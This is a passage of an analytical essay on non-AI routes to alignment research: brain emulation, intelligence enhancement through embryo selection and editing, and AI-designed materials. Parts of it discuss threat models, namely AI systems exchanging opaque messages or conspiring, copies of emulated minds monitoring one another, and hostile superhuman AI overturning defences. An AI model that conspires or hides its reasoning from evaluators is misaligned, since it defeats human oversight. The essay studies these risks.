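
### Inferring how each neuron behaves

A connectome shows which neurons connect, but it doesn't show how they respond. A common simple model treats the voltage $V_i$ of neuron $i$ as

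$$\tau \frac{dV_i}{dt} = -(V_i - V_0) + \sum_j w_{ij}\, s_j(t).$$

Here $s_j(t)$ is the signal from neuron $j$, $w_{ij}$ is the strength of its connection to neuron $i$, $V_0$ is the resting voltage, and $\tau$ sets how quickly the neuron returns to it. When $V_i$ passes a threshold, neuron $i$ fires. The connectome shows which $w_{ij}$ are nonzero, but researchers still have to estimate their values, the other constants, and the rules by which the connections change as the brain learns.

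Even without those rules, a model based on wiring can reproduce some of an animal's neural activity and behavior. In 2024, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built a model from the fly connectome and data on which connections excite the next neuron and which inhibit it. When they simulated the taste of sugar, the model's activity reasonably matched recordings from real flies. The model reproduced a single act of feeding and of grooming, but most of its neurons were silent, and it could not fly, court or learn.

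An emulated researcher would have to learn, which requires changes in the strengths of the connections between its neurons. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, most existing models hold these strengths fixed, which might preserve plausible behaviour for seconds or minutes. The rules that change the strengths over hours and days are much less well understood. These rules also seem sensitive to small chemical differences, since some sedatives impair memory and antidepressants can alter emotional reactions. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might therefore resemble someone who had taken a drug for years.

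A specialised AI could try to predict a neuron's behaviour from its shape and molecules. The task somewhat resembles AlphaFold's, because recordings of real neurons can serve as ground truth. But neuroscience has no archive comparable to the Protein Data Bank. Researchers need recordings and wiring from the same animal, and such datasets are extremely rare. One collaboration recorded 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish and then scanned its brain. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and the team expected to finish the connectome in 2026.

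Laboratories could also grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them and measure how their molecules have changed. Each measurement destroys the neurons, and new ones take one to three months to mature. The same 2026 essay estimates about $100 million for a million measurements and $5–10 billion for a hundred million, but nobody knows how many an AI would need.

Zanichelli and colleagues would start with small animals, where researchers can measure both structure and activity. A model could learn how the two are related, and researchers could then apply the model to mammal brains. The plan is sensible, but it depends on human neurons following rules that the model can learn from smaller animals.

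### Running the model

In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs). The simulation ran at 1/120th of normal speed, taking about ten hours to cover about five minutes of brain activity. They guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, between a tenth and a fifth of the number in a human brain. They showed that computers can simulate as many neurons as a human brain has, but their model was far from an emulation.

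The main computing problem is holding the state of all the synapses in memory and moving data between chips quickly enough. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that one emulation at normal speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 GPUs equivalent to Nvidia's H100. At $2 an hour each, its central figure of 20,000 would cost $40,000 an hour. That figure may be too low, because the essay estimates that an emulation needs 3 to 5 petabytes of memory and 20,000 of these chips hold only 1.6. Engineers would have to shrink the model by about half or more to fit it.

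Speeding up a brain emulation is harder still. The computer has to update every neuron once for each 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, and the calculation alone takes about 11 microseconds per update. At five times normal speed, each update must finish within 20 microseconds, which leaves about 9 microseconds for communication between chips. At ten times normal speed, the limit is 10 microseconds, which is less than the calculation takes.

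Emulated researchers would be much less useful at five times normal speed. Yudkowsky's century of research would take twenty years instead of less than four days, and running his fifty researchers all year would cost about $17.5 billion. New kinds of chip could change these numbers, and a specialised AI might help design them or find calculations that engineers could safely simplify. Engineers could also train a smaller neural network to imitate the emulation, but that network would be a simulation and might lack the qualities that made people trust the emulation.

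### Checking it against the original

Engineers cannot require an emulation to do exactly what the original person would have done, because no practical model will match a brain exactly, and brains are almost certainly chaotic, so tiny differences grow. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Faithful simulation*, asks how to tell an AI which differences are acceptable when it uploads someone. For example, a small error in modeling serotonin might turn a kind person into a psychopath.

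Errors that all point in the same direction are the most worrying. Suppose each of $N$ synapses has an error of typical size $\varepsilon$. If the errors are random and independent, most of them cancel out and their sum is about $\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$. If they all point in the same direction, the sum is $\varepsilon N$. With 170 trillion synapses, the second sum is about 13 million times the first. Either kind of error might look negligible in a test on a single synapse.

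Yudkowsky hoped that engineers could test small circuits, such as two interacting cortical columns, and infer from them that the whole brain would work. A commenter suggested training a second, equally capable AI to tell the model's behaviour from that of real tissue. Engineers would accept the model if the second AI could not find a difference. Someone, apparently Yudkowsky, replied that this was promising but that tests on columns might miss small differences that together gave the emulated person an 80% chance of schizophrenia. Or the second AI might always find some difference, and then the test could not separate good emulations from bad ones.

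The second AI could be a single-domain system trained on neural recordings. An early step is ZAPBench, a 2025 benchmark that scores how well models predict the later activity of the recorded zebrafish neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues want broader tests that also cover behaviour in a body and responses to switching particular neurons on or off. For a human emulation, psychologists and the emulated person's colleagues would have to judge whether the person still reasoned and behaved normally.

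Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, because engineers will combine data from many brains, so there may be no original to compare an emulation with. A generic emulation would also have no career in alignment and no record of good character. The proposal needs copies of particular people, which are harder to make than the emulations in most cost estimates.

### Analysis and measurement

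AI helps whole brain emulation most with analyzing existing data, such as tracing neurons, compressing images and fitting a model to recordings. It helps less with recording living neurons, because software cannot recover a signal that no instrument captured.

Current instruments fall far short of recording the activity of a whole brain. Optical microscopes can record about a million mouse neurons 20 times a second, or 20 million readings a second. Schons assumes that a full recording would need 200 readings a second from every neuron. That is 14 billion readings a second for a mouse, about 700 times the present rate, and 17.2 trillion for a human, about 860,000 times the present rate. Light also penetrates only a short way into living brain tissue, and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through.

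A narrow AI system that could predict well how neurons behave from their structure would make most of these recordings unnecessary, but people would first have to measure enough neurons to train it. Such a system would therefore be more valuable than another improvement in tracing, and much harder to build.

Schons doubts that AI will speed up the whole project as much as it speeds up the computing, because the project's pace depends largely on chemistry and tissue handling. Schons roughly guesses that the first convincing mouse emulation would cost about $1 billion and the first human one tens of billions, perhaps by the late 2040s. Either could easily cost ten times as much. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also expects human emulation to take a few decades.

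### Whether structure reveals function

Sceptics often point out that nobody has yet convincingly emulated the roundworm's 300 or so neurons, even though researchers published its connectome in 1986. Schons replies that the worm is unusually difficult to record because its head swings constantly and its body twists into shapes that tracking software cannot follow. This explains why data on its neural activity are missing, but it also confirms that a connectome is not enough without them.

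Eth argued that the missing information lies inside the cells. Synapses and the branches of neurons do some of the brain's computing, and neurons also influence one another through about 200 less common chemicals and through electric fields. Eth expected researchers to need nanoscale neural probes that would sit inside a living brain and monitor many chemical signals across large circuits. The probes would have to work in a living brain because dead tissue shows only structure, and neurons in a dish may behave differently.

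Anders Sandberg and Bostrom proposed a route without such probes in their 2008 roadmap for brain emulation. Automated machines would scan dead brains, and researchers would refine their models with experiments on living neurons in dishes. Expansion microscopy has since made this more plausible, because it shows which proteins a synapse contains as well as its shape. But the scan is still only a snapshot, so Eth's objection remains strong when applied to learning, which changes synapses over hours and days.

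Much of the chemistry may not matter. In a discussion of *No software/hardware separation in the brain*, a commenter with 23 years in computational neuroscience still largely believed that neurons, rather than the molecules inside them, are the right level of detail. The fly model partly supports this view for brief reflexes. Researchers would need an emulated animal that learns as the real one does to settle the question for long-term behaviour.

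### Partial success and neuromorphic AI

Research on emulation might first produce neuromorphic AI, which would borrow principles from the brain without copying any particular person. Eth compares three routes to human-level AI, and Bostrom considered this one the most dangerous. Neuromorphic AI would be messier than an AI written from scratch, which would make it harder to align, and it would lack the compassion that an emulated person might have. Eth draws a J-shaped curve in which expected safety falls as an AI becomes more like a brain, then rises steeply once the copy is close enough to carry human values.

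Eth thought nanoscale probes could help developers avoid the bottom of the curve, because emulation would probably require the probes, whereas neuromorphic AI might need only general principles. The probes would also help neuromorphic AI arrive before AI written from scratch, but Eth expected a larger gap between those two, so the probes would be less likely to change which came first. For example, if neuromorphic AI were two years ahead of emulation, probes that sped up emulation by three years more than neuromorphic AI would reverse the order. If AI written from scratch were twenty years ahead of both, a three-year gain would not change the order.

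*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that the research would stay dangerous until it had almost succeeded, because solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would give AI developers useful pieces of the brain's design without giving anyone an emulated person. Scientists are also far more likely to get some of the brain's abilities into a computer than all of them. Keeping the work secret might help, but such a large project would probably leak.

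The essay's second argument is that engineers who use machine learning to fill gaps in what they know about neurons may build something that works without behaving like a human brain. It might resemble a person for thirty seconds and then slowly diverge as its artificial learning rules took over. A specialised AI that infers how neurons learn would therefore need to be trained to match real neurons closely, rather than to make the finished emulation more capable.

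*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* makes a possible exception for connectomics, since a wiring diagram need not reveal the brain's learning algorithm. One commenter on the essay went further and considered mapping whole brains beneficial. If they are right, tracing the brain's wiring is the safest task to give a specialised AI, but working out how neurons learn, the step where help is most needed, carries most of the risk.

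How much this risk matters now depends on whether AI developers still need ideas from the brain. They have made rapid progress with systems that copy very little of the brain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. That seems a fair estimate for general research funding, but it applies less well to a project that discovered how the brain learns so much from so little experience.

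### Emulations that suffer

A flawed emulation might be confused, terrified or in pain, and unable to report it. Philosophers disagree about whether software can feel anything. But the case for emulated researchers depends on them working just like human minds, so their makers would have little reason to assume that they felt nothing.

Testing makes the problem worse. In Arbital's *Faithful simulation*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that checks an uploading method by running millions of trial brains for ten seconds each, which might create and kill millions of people. This is one reason to prefer tests on small circuits, which are presumably too simple to be people. Engineers could also save a troubled emulation's state and pause it instead of deleting it, although they might not know how to repair it.

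In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a 2008 online debate that MIRI later published as a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) consider companies that look for cheaper ways to run emulations and check whether each one stays sane. Yudkowsky said that this would involve torture and murder, while Hanson saw nothing obviously unethical in experimenting on a willing emulated volunteer, or on oneself. Consent is a reasonable answer to Yudkowsky's objection for a healthy emulation that can still ask to stop, but a poor one for a damaged copy, which may no longer understand what the original person agreed to.

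### Copies that change

Even a perfect emulation might change after engineers copied it or sped it up. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky described emulations as modified humans, including "lots of smart people that seemed nice at first all slowly going insane". Copies of one person would have the same weaknesses, so a fault that developed in one might develop in all.

Hanson and the researcher Carl Shulman discussed whether copies would stay loyal to one another. Hanson expected companies to choose people for their sanity and earning power, and doubted that such people would make unusually loyal copies. He pointed out that twins fight and that ideologues split into factions. Shulman thought a government would probably take over any company that was about to release emulations, because they could upset the world's economy and military balance. The government's leaders could then select people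 for shared values and test their loyalty after uploading.

Shulman also thought there were ways to prevent the copies' values from drifting, even before anyone knew how to modify human nature. Copies could monitor one another, vote on disputes and enforce the result. They would have a strong reason to cooperate if they believed that open competition would end in disaster. These measures might catch a single copy whose values changed, but they would work badly if all the copies changed in the same way. A project could deal with that by regularly restarting the copies from an early saved state, but they would then lose whatever they had learned since, and many might regard the restart as death.

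Loyal copies could endanger everyone else. Shulman feared an arms race for a technology that might let the winner disarm all its rivals, and wanted treaties backed by inspections. Hanson replied that emulation was no more likely to cause a war than other inventions that lower costs, and that Shulman was assuming the hostility he predicted. Their disagreement depends largely on speed. If emulations run only five times faster than people and cost $40,000 an hour, rivals have years to respond.

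More of Shulman's concern would be justified if emulations were much cheaper and faster. He asked Hanson to imagine a million copies, each running a thousand times faster than a living person, trying to build a superhuman AI. In one month they would do about 83 million years of work. They could spend that time solving the alignment problem or building the dangerous AI. Enhancing living people would avoid this particular risk.

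## Enhancing human intelligence

Biological enhancement would try to make researchers' living brains better at thinking. Enhanced people could not copy themselves or run at computer speed as emulated researchers could, but nobody would have to reproduce a mind in software.

### The case for enhanced researchers

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that today's researchers would recognise a real solution to alignment. Scientists get attached to their theories and often give them up only when experiments force them to. The If Anyone Builds It supplement cites Einstein as evidence that people can do better. He worked out general relativity by thinking hard about a few faint clues, long before anyone could compare clocks on satellites with clocks on the ground.

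Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann could do this reliably. Such people might notice when they were rationalising or favouring evidence that suited them. They would still make mistakes, but they would not be systematically overconfident in an unfamiliar field, and if they expected a clever idea to work, it would.

Enhanced people would also have essentially the same emotions and brain architecture as everyone else, and Yudkowsky and Soares believe that the smartest humans have the same basic prosocial motives as other people. The enhanced people would only have to be smart enough to design an aligned superintelligence, so they would not have to keep their own minds stable while becoming one. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that such a group might try to seize power, and they would want its members to be visibly altruistic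 from the start, to become smarter only slowly, and to work in a well-designed institution.

The argument about motives is stronger than the argument about judgement. Clever people exist, and their motives are recognisably human. But nobody has met a person two steps beyond von Neumann, so it is a guess that such a person would notice their own errors. Einstein is also a mixed example, because he spent his last three decades on a unified theory of physics that never worked.

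Yudkowsky and Soares call the plan very uncertain and want humanity to explore several other paths that don't rely on AI. They also say the plan cannot run alongside a race to superintelligence, because even if AI-assisted medicine produced people much smarter than Einstein, they probably could not solve alignment under the pressure of an arms race.

### How much enhancement the plan needs

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on enhancement, surveys the possible methods in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*. His goal is to produce many people whose intelligence is seven standard deviations above average, which is an IQ of 205 on the usual scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points. If intelligence follows a bell curve that far out, about one person in a trillion would reach that level, and far fewer than a trillion people have ever lived. No test can measure such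 a score, so the figure is mainly useful for explaining why he dismisses better sleep, brain training and stimulants as too weak.

A general obstacle is what he calls Algernon's law. If a simple change to the brain would have made our ancestors smarter without any drawbacks, evolution would probably have made it already. Anyone trying to enhance intelligence therefore has to find changes that evolution could not make, or whose drawbacks no longer matter. For example, a brain that uses more energy was a handicap when food was scarce but is hardly one now.

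### Choosing among embryos

Parents in the United States can already buy embryo selection for intelligence. During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic fertilises several eggs, takes a few cells from each embryo and reads the DNA. A company then calculates a polygenic score for each embryo, which adds up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic variants associated with a trait. The parents use these scores to choose which embryo to implant.

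The expected gain in IQ, compared with implanting an average embryo, is

$$G = 15 \times m_n \times \sqrt{\frac{R^2}{2}}.$$

Here $m_n$ is the expected best of $n$ random draws from a bell curve, in standard deviations, and $R^2$ is the fraction of the variation in intelligence that the score explains. The formula divides $R^2$ by two because embryos from one couple show only about half as much genetic variation as unrelated people do. For ten embryos $m_n$ is 1.54, so a score that explains 10% of the variation gives

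$$G = 15 \times 1.54 \times \sqrt{0.05} \approx 5.2 \text{ points}.$$

A typical IVF cycle produces about five embryos, according to *Superbabies*, an essay on genetic enhancement. With five, the gain falls to 3.9 points. Even with a hundred, it would be only 8.4, because each extra embryo is less likely to beat the best one so far. Karavani and colleagues (2019), in *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility*, found the same pattern and estimated a gain of about 2.5 points with the predictors of the time. Results for individual families also depend heavily on chance. When Karavani and colleagues tested a height score on 28 real families, the child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven, as Science News reported in *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work*. In five families, that child was shorter than the family's average.

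The gain also depends on how well the score works within a family. Most studies compare unrelated people, as King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict?* points out, and in those studies a score can be accurate for reasons that don't help parents choose between embryos. Suppose parents with certain variants also own more books. Their children may do well partly because of the books, but the score includes that benefit as an effect of the variants. Differences in ancestry and region, and the tendency of similar people to marry each other, can also inflate a score. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs* lists all these effects as reasons why predictions weaken among siblings. Two embryos from the same couple would grow up with the same books, so that part of the score doesn't help the parents choose between them. If a variant's effect between siblings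 is 70% of its apparent effect between strangers, the gain from ten embryos falls from 5.2 points to 3.6.

In September 2026 the company Nucleus Genomics advertised a model that could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), the 14 points are the expected gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. The gain over an average embryo is half that, about 7 points. Nucleus says its score explains about 19% of the variation in ability between siblings, for which the formula gives a gain of 7.1 points.

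So the arithmetic is right, but the 19% is in doubt. Nucleus tested its score against a reasoning test from the UK Biobank, a large medical database, and adjusted the result upwards for the test's unreliability. Some adjustment is reasonable, because noise in a test hides part of a real association. But if the reliability were 0.6, for example, the unadjusted figure would be about 11%, and the expected gain on the test itself would be 5.5 points. That would fit the estimate in The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* that an ideal score of this kind could add at most about 6 points when selecting from ten embryos.

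Even a gain of 7 IQ points would not make a family's children smarter than Einstein. If every couple's children gained that much, the number of people with an IQ above 160 would rise several-fold, because a small shift in the average has a large effect on the extremes. But every couple would have to use IVF and produce ten embryos.

### Lab-grown eggs and sperm, and edited embryos

In 2013 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom proposed repeating embryo selection many times without waiting for children to grow up. A laboratory would choose the best embryo, turn its cells into eggs or sperm, combine them with those from another chosen embryo, and select again. In *Meiosis is all you need*, metacelsus suggests skipping the embryos. Cells in a dish would go through meiosis, the division that shuffles genes and produces eggs and sperm, and the laboratory would select among the resulting cells.

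Benson-Tilsen estimates the gain from using a score that explains one ninth of the variation in intelligence, and so has a correlation of one third with it. If repeated selection raised the score by 10 standard deviations, intelligence would rise by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 IQ points. If the variants' effects between siblings are again only 70% of their apparent size, the gain would be 35 points. Both figures assume that the effects of variants keep adding up in combinations that no living person has, which nobody has tested.

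The missing prerequisite is control over a cell's epigenetic state, the chemical marks on its DNA that help determine which genes are active. Natural eggs and sperm carry particular patterns of marks, and an embryo with the wrong ones may not develop properly. Benson-Tilsen considers this the main bottleneck. Conception, a startup backed by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, is trying to turn blood cells into human eggs, according to City News Service's *Super babies?*

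A laboratory might instead assemble a genome from chosen chromosomes. In *High-fidelity human chromosome transfer and elimination*, Petris and colleagues (2025) moved a human chromosome into special cells where they could modify it, then used it to replace the matching chromosome in other human cells with little genetic damage. They worked with cultured cells, so the problem of the epigenetic state remains.

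Editing an embryo directly might avoid some of that problem, but it requires knowing which variants cause higher intelligence, whereas selection only needs variants that reliably predict it. If two neighbouring variants are almost always inherited together and only one affects intelligence, editing the other achieves nothing. Editing would also take many changes. If each added 0.2 IQ points, a gain of 10 points would take fifty successful edits, and every edit could damage DNA elsewhere. The National Academies' *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020) discusses the much simpler case of diseases caused by a single gene. *Methods for strong human germline engineering* predicts that developers will begin with a few edits and gradually make more.

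### Changing adult brains

Treating adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up and could help people who already work on alignment. But nobody has a method that is likely to work. Gene editors would have to reach a large share of the brain's cells without doing too much damage. Many genes that affect intelligence have their effect in childhood, so changing them later may do little. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit for adult editing is a gain of two or three standard deviations in intelligence.

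The electrodes in current brain implants damage the tissue around them, killing more neurons than they record. One design in Benson-Tilsen's overview would use implants to add fast connections between distant parts of the same brain. He guesses that this would need more than a million connections, while current implants provide fewer than ten thousand. Linking two people's brains might need far fewer, but he is unsure how much it would improve their thinking. Surgeons might also transplant new neurons, but nobody knows how to grow good enough ones or get them to function as part of the brain.

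Methods for enhancing adults may not even be faster to develop. An online *FAQ* on whether AI will arrive too soon for genetic enhancement argues that geneticists can already use the billions of people alive as a huge natural experiment, whereas a researcher who treats one volunteer and waits a year gets a single data point. Animal tests can show whether a treatment is safe but not whether it improves human reasoning. Researchers would therefore need many slow experiments, one after another.

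### What a specialised biology model could do

Yudkowsky has said that if he could dictate the laws, he would ban advanced AI but exempt systems trained only on biology and not on internet text. Such a system would be suited to several steps in enhancing human intelligence.

Predicting unintended edits is probably the best fit. Given an editing tool and a genome, a model would list the places where the tool might cut by mistake, and a laboratory can check the list by sequencing edited cells. A model could also predict which of several neighbouring variants changes a gene's activity, which laboratories could test in cultured cells. Other models might propose chemical treatments that bring a lab-grown egg closer to a natural one, or design particles that carry an editor into neurons. None of these tasks requires the AI to model what people believe or want.

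A model would help less with the polygenic score, because the score's accuracy depends heavily on how many people have both given their DNA and taken a good test of their abilities. Better statistics can extract more from the existing records, but researchers still have to test people. No prediction from cells can establish that a child with an unprecedented combination of variants will be healthy at thirty. That takes animal studies, cautious trials and decades of observation. The oldest known children from polygenic selection are only a little over five, according to City News Service.

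These waits limit how much time AI can save. Suppose laboratory work takes ten years, and the children then need twenty-five to grow up and train as researchers. A model that made the laboratory work instantaneous would shorten the total wait from thirty-five years to twenty-five.

### Regulation in 2025 and 2026

American companies sell intelligence scores for embryos, although the American Society for Reproductive Medicine, the main professional body for US fertility doctors, concluded in December 2025 that clinics should not offer polygenic embryo screening for now because it is new and unproven. In September 2026 an advertising watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it could accurately identify a couple's smartest embryo, and Nucleus said it would appeal. Freedom Bunker reports both decisions, neither of which is a legal ban. Ishii (2026), in *Precautions for polygenic embryo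 selection*, wants policymakers to consider a ban, perhaps with later exceptions for serious diseases that appear in adulthood.

The law is much stricter about editing. Many countries forbid starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In the United States, Congress has repeatedly renewed a 2015 provision that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of the practice. Parents can therefore legally buy only the weakest method, and a project to produce researchers more capable than Einstein would need governments to permit far more radical ones.

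### Waiting for the children

The *FAQ* concedes that if artificial general intelligence arrives within fifteen years, genetic enhancement of children will be "almost totally useless". Its reply is that nobody should be so sure of the date. Suppose dangerous AI has a 10% chance of arriving in each year that it has not yet arrived. If enhanced people would save the world in year 50, then bringing that forward to year 40 raises the chance of survival by

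$$0.9^{40} - 0.9^{50} \approx 0.01,$$

or about one percentage point. With a yearly chance of 5%, the benefit is about five points.

Raising the chance of human survival by a percentage point is worth a great deal, but the calculation assumes that enhancement would succeed completely. If dangerous AI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, there is only a 7% chance that it will not have arrived by the time a child conceived today turns twenty-five. The *FAQ* makes a better argument for enhancement in the case where governments halt AI development. A halt may not last, so somebody has to use the time to prepare for its end, and enhancement is one of the few proposals that could make use of several decades.

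### Intelligence and judgement

Yudkowsky and Soares want people who know when they are wrong, but embryo scores predict results on reasoning tests. Benson-Tilsen discusses this gap in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, which lists ways human intelligence amplification (HIA) could backfire. He writes that alignment depends unusually heavily on patience, humility and the habit of looking for flaws in one's own ideas, and that these traits are less closely related to IQ than technical skill is. He compares making people more capable without making them wiser to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control.

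One commenter pointed out that almost none of the millions of people with an IQ above 145 are trying to reduce the risk from AI. The commenter concluded that strategic judgement has surprisingly little to do with intelligence.

Benson-Tilsen's answer is to enhance many people. Judgement and creativity would still vary among them, so some would have both exceptional intelligence and the other qualities that alignment needs. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) he also argues that wisdom is a difficult mental task, which more intelligence should help with. Relying on numbers is sensible if enhancement becomes common. It would not help a small project, which would have to select people for judgement separately, and nobody has a test of judgement as good as the tests for IQ.

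### Health, fairness and eugenics

Genes usually affect several traits. AFHU, a charity that supports the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, noted in its summary of Karavani's study that the genes linked to high IQ are also somewhat linked to anorexia. Parents could also select against known risks, but each extra requirement weakens selection for intelligence. Benson-Tilsen replies that stronger methods could give children exceptionally good genetic prospects for physical and mental health as well. That is plausible for common diseases that genetic scores predict well. Stronger methods would protect less against a harm that appears only in extreme combinations of genes, because nobody would know to select against it.

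A child cannot consent to being enhanced. Ishii worries that parents will have false expectations and treat children as products. A programme to produce alignment researchers would make that worse, because its children would be expected from birth to do a particular job, and many might reasonably choose a different one.

Cost is another problem. City News Service puts a full cycle of sequencing and selection at $50,000 to $200,000, so most customers are rich. If the technology worked well and stayed expensive, wealthy families could pass on a biological advantage as well as money. The scores also work badly for people who are not of European ancestry because the training data include too few of them, according to Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*. Public funding could widen access, and genetic studies of more diverse populations could make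 the scores work better for other ancestries.

The plan also recalls the eugenics movement. In the twentieth century, American states forcibly sterilised more than 60,000 people, many for supposedly low intelligence. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Polygenic Traits, Human Embryos, and Eugenic Dreams* connects embryo scoring with that history, and Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of eugenics. Defenders answer that parents would choose freely and the state would stop nobody from having children.

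Free choice is a real difference, but parents may feel pressure to use a technology that has benefited their children's classmates. *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 61% of people in one study were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits. A government that believed human survival depended on enhanced researchers would also have a strong motive to take the choice away from parents.

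Benson-Tilsen assumes that anyone should be able to use enhancement, because restricting it would be unfair and probably impossible. That conflicts with the carefully chosen, altruistic team that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. A small team would be easier to supervise but would concentrate power, while open access would spread power but also enhance people who want to build dangerous AI.

### Smarter people building dangerous AI

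Enhancement might speed up AI development more than alignment. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen notes that people who build more capable AI can run many experiments in parallel and immediately see what works. Alignment researchers have fewer useful experiments, and often need to understand one difficulty before they can start on the next. Companies also pay very well for work on AI, so a clever child growing up with today's incentives may well choose that work.

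He gives the opposing case in *HIA and X-risk part 1*. Hardly anyone believes that making people less intelligent would reduce the danger, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the safest. Smarter developers might also understand the danger sooner and stop, since most of them don't want to die. Building an AI that reliably does good is harder than building one that causes havoc, so extra intelligence should help most with building the good one.

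Laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are now and might not cope with a sudden change, which weakens the argument from coincidence. The hope that smarter developers would stop also has little support so far, since very clever people are building advanced AI despite years of warnings.

Yudkowsky and Soares would halt AI development before anyone enhanced researchers, which would remove much of this danger if the halt held. But governments can find a large data centre by its chips and electricity use much more easily than a few people working out new ideas on ordinary computers. Benson-Tilsen expects enhancement to speed up that kind of research most, because it depends more on difficult ideas than on money.

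## Materials engineering and molecular manufacturing

An AI could design materials while knowing almost nothing about people, because a material's physical properties don't depend on who uses it. This makes materials engineering an attractive field for a single-domain system. But a new material helps with alignment only if engineers can turn it into a device that matters to alignment.

### What better materials could do for alignment

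Brain emulation needs one such device, a faster microscope. Many electron detectors contain a scintillator, a material that gives off light when an electron hits it. Suppose the scintillator's afterglow limits how fast a microscope can scan, and an AI proposes a crystal whose glow fades in half the time. If a laboratory can grow the crystal and a manufacturer can build it into detectors, scanning a human brain with electron microscopes would take half as long and might cost half as much. The scan would still take about 95,000 microscope-years. A model trained only on crystals would not help with expansion microscopy, which relies on gels and fluorescent labels.

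Better materials could also make computers faster, so that researchers could run emulations at higher speeds or test more AI models. Slow communication between chips is one limit on emulation speed, so a material that moved data faster would help. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner et al., 2023) describes layered crystals as promising for electronics, and its predictions raised the number thought to be stable from about 1,000 to about 52,000. The review *Low-Dimensional Materials* describes another search, in which Bagheri and colleagues used machine learning to screen over 150,000 structures and found 887 new candidates that might peel into very thin sheets. Chip makers would still have to learn to make large, nearly flawless sheets. Faster chips would also help people who build dangerous AI.

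The third possibility is to use new materials and machines to make the world harder for a hostile AI to overturn. This idea comes from Drexler and is the most direct answer to Yudkowsky's claim that no safe AI is strong enough to matter.

### Drexler's defensively stable world

The question in the reply attributed to Nate Soares was how anyone could use weak AI systems to stop stronger ones from destroying the world six months later. Drexler agreed that this was the key question and outlined an answer. Systems his critic would call weak can still excel at engineering design, strategic planning and adversarial testing, provided each task is limited in time and resources. He would use such focused systems to help people develop and deploy "the physical basis for a defensively stable world". He thought some extraordinarily capable technologies could be ready quite quickly.

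In this scenario the defenders move first. They can gather as many physical resources as they need before any attack, and can restrict what potential adversaries obtain. Drexler would also fund ongoing exercises in which one team uses the best hostile planning available to look for weaknesses and another team fixes them. His critic had asked for something that would flip the table, and Drexler described his plan as "reinforcing the table and bolting it to the floor". Strong AI systems could then make any plan, but their plans would have little effect.

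Drexler did not list the defences in this reply. Plausible examples include cheap filters that remove germs from the air in every public building, and a power grid that keeps working when attackers disable part of it. Both would benefit from better materials, and both would also be useful against human attackers.

Drexler also explained how people could rely on AI systems whose internal reasoning they can't follow. The models that develop a proposal may exchange messages that nobody understands, as engineers' software already does. But the proposal itself has to call for concrete actions, and evaluators can favour proposals with clear explanations that survive scrutiny. He doubted that a large, varied group of AI systems would manage to conspire, especially if developers deliberately made them different.

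Only part of this plan suits a single-domain system. An AI could design a filter without understanding people, but strategic planning and hostile planning largely require predicting what adversaries will do. Restricting other people's resources also takes political power, which a materials model can't provide. A superhuman AI may also think of weaknesses that a testing team missed. The plan is therefore more convincing as a defence against an AI somewhat beyond human ability than against a superintelligence. It is still one of the better uses for modest technologies, because each defence helps a little even if the others are never built.

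### GNoME and the prediction of stable crystals

The best-known AI for materials is GNoME, which Merchant and colleagues built at Google DeepMind. It predicts whether a proposed crystal would be stable, meaning that its atoms could not lower their energy by rearranging themselves into other substances. If $E$ is the crystal's energy per atom, and the competing substances have energies $E_i$ and take up fractions $x_i$ of the atoms, the crystal's margin is

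$$\Delta E = E - \min \sum_i x_i E_i,$$

where the minimum covers every mixture with the same overall composition. A crystal at −2.05 electronvolts per atom, whose best competing mixture is at −2.00, has a margin of −50 millielectronvolts (meV) and counts as stable. If someone later finds a mixture at −2.07, the crystal comes off the list.

GNoME started with about 69,000 materials from the Materials Project, a public database. The researchers generated more than a billion candidates by swapping atoms in known crystals, and a neural network estimated each candidate's energy. They then checked the most promising ones with density functional theory (DFT), a standard approximate method for calculating how electrons behave. The results became training data for the next round. After six rounds, DFT confirmed more than 80% of the crystals that the network picked as stable, up from less than 6%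 at the start. A second version, which received only a chemical formula, improved from less than 3% to 33%.

The search found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with those already known. Of these, 381,000 remained stable when the researchers also compared them with one another. About 40,000 earlier crystals brought the total to 421,000.

GNoME meets most of the conditions that made protein structure a good target for AI. It also has an advantage over AlphaFold, because developers can calculate as many new examples as their computing budget allows. But GNoME learned from these calculations, whereas AlphaFold learned from structures measured in laboratories. GNoME's 80% success rate measures how often its predictions agree with density functional theory (DFT), which can be wrong.

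While DeepMind was working on GNoME, other researchers independently made 736 of the crystals it predicted. This shows that GNoME can find real crystals, but not how many of its other predictions are false.

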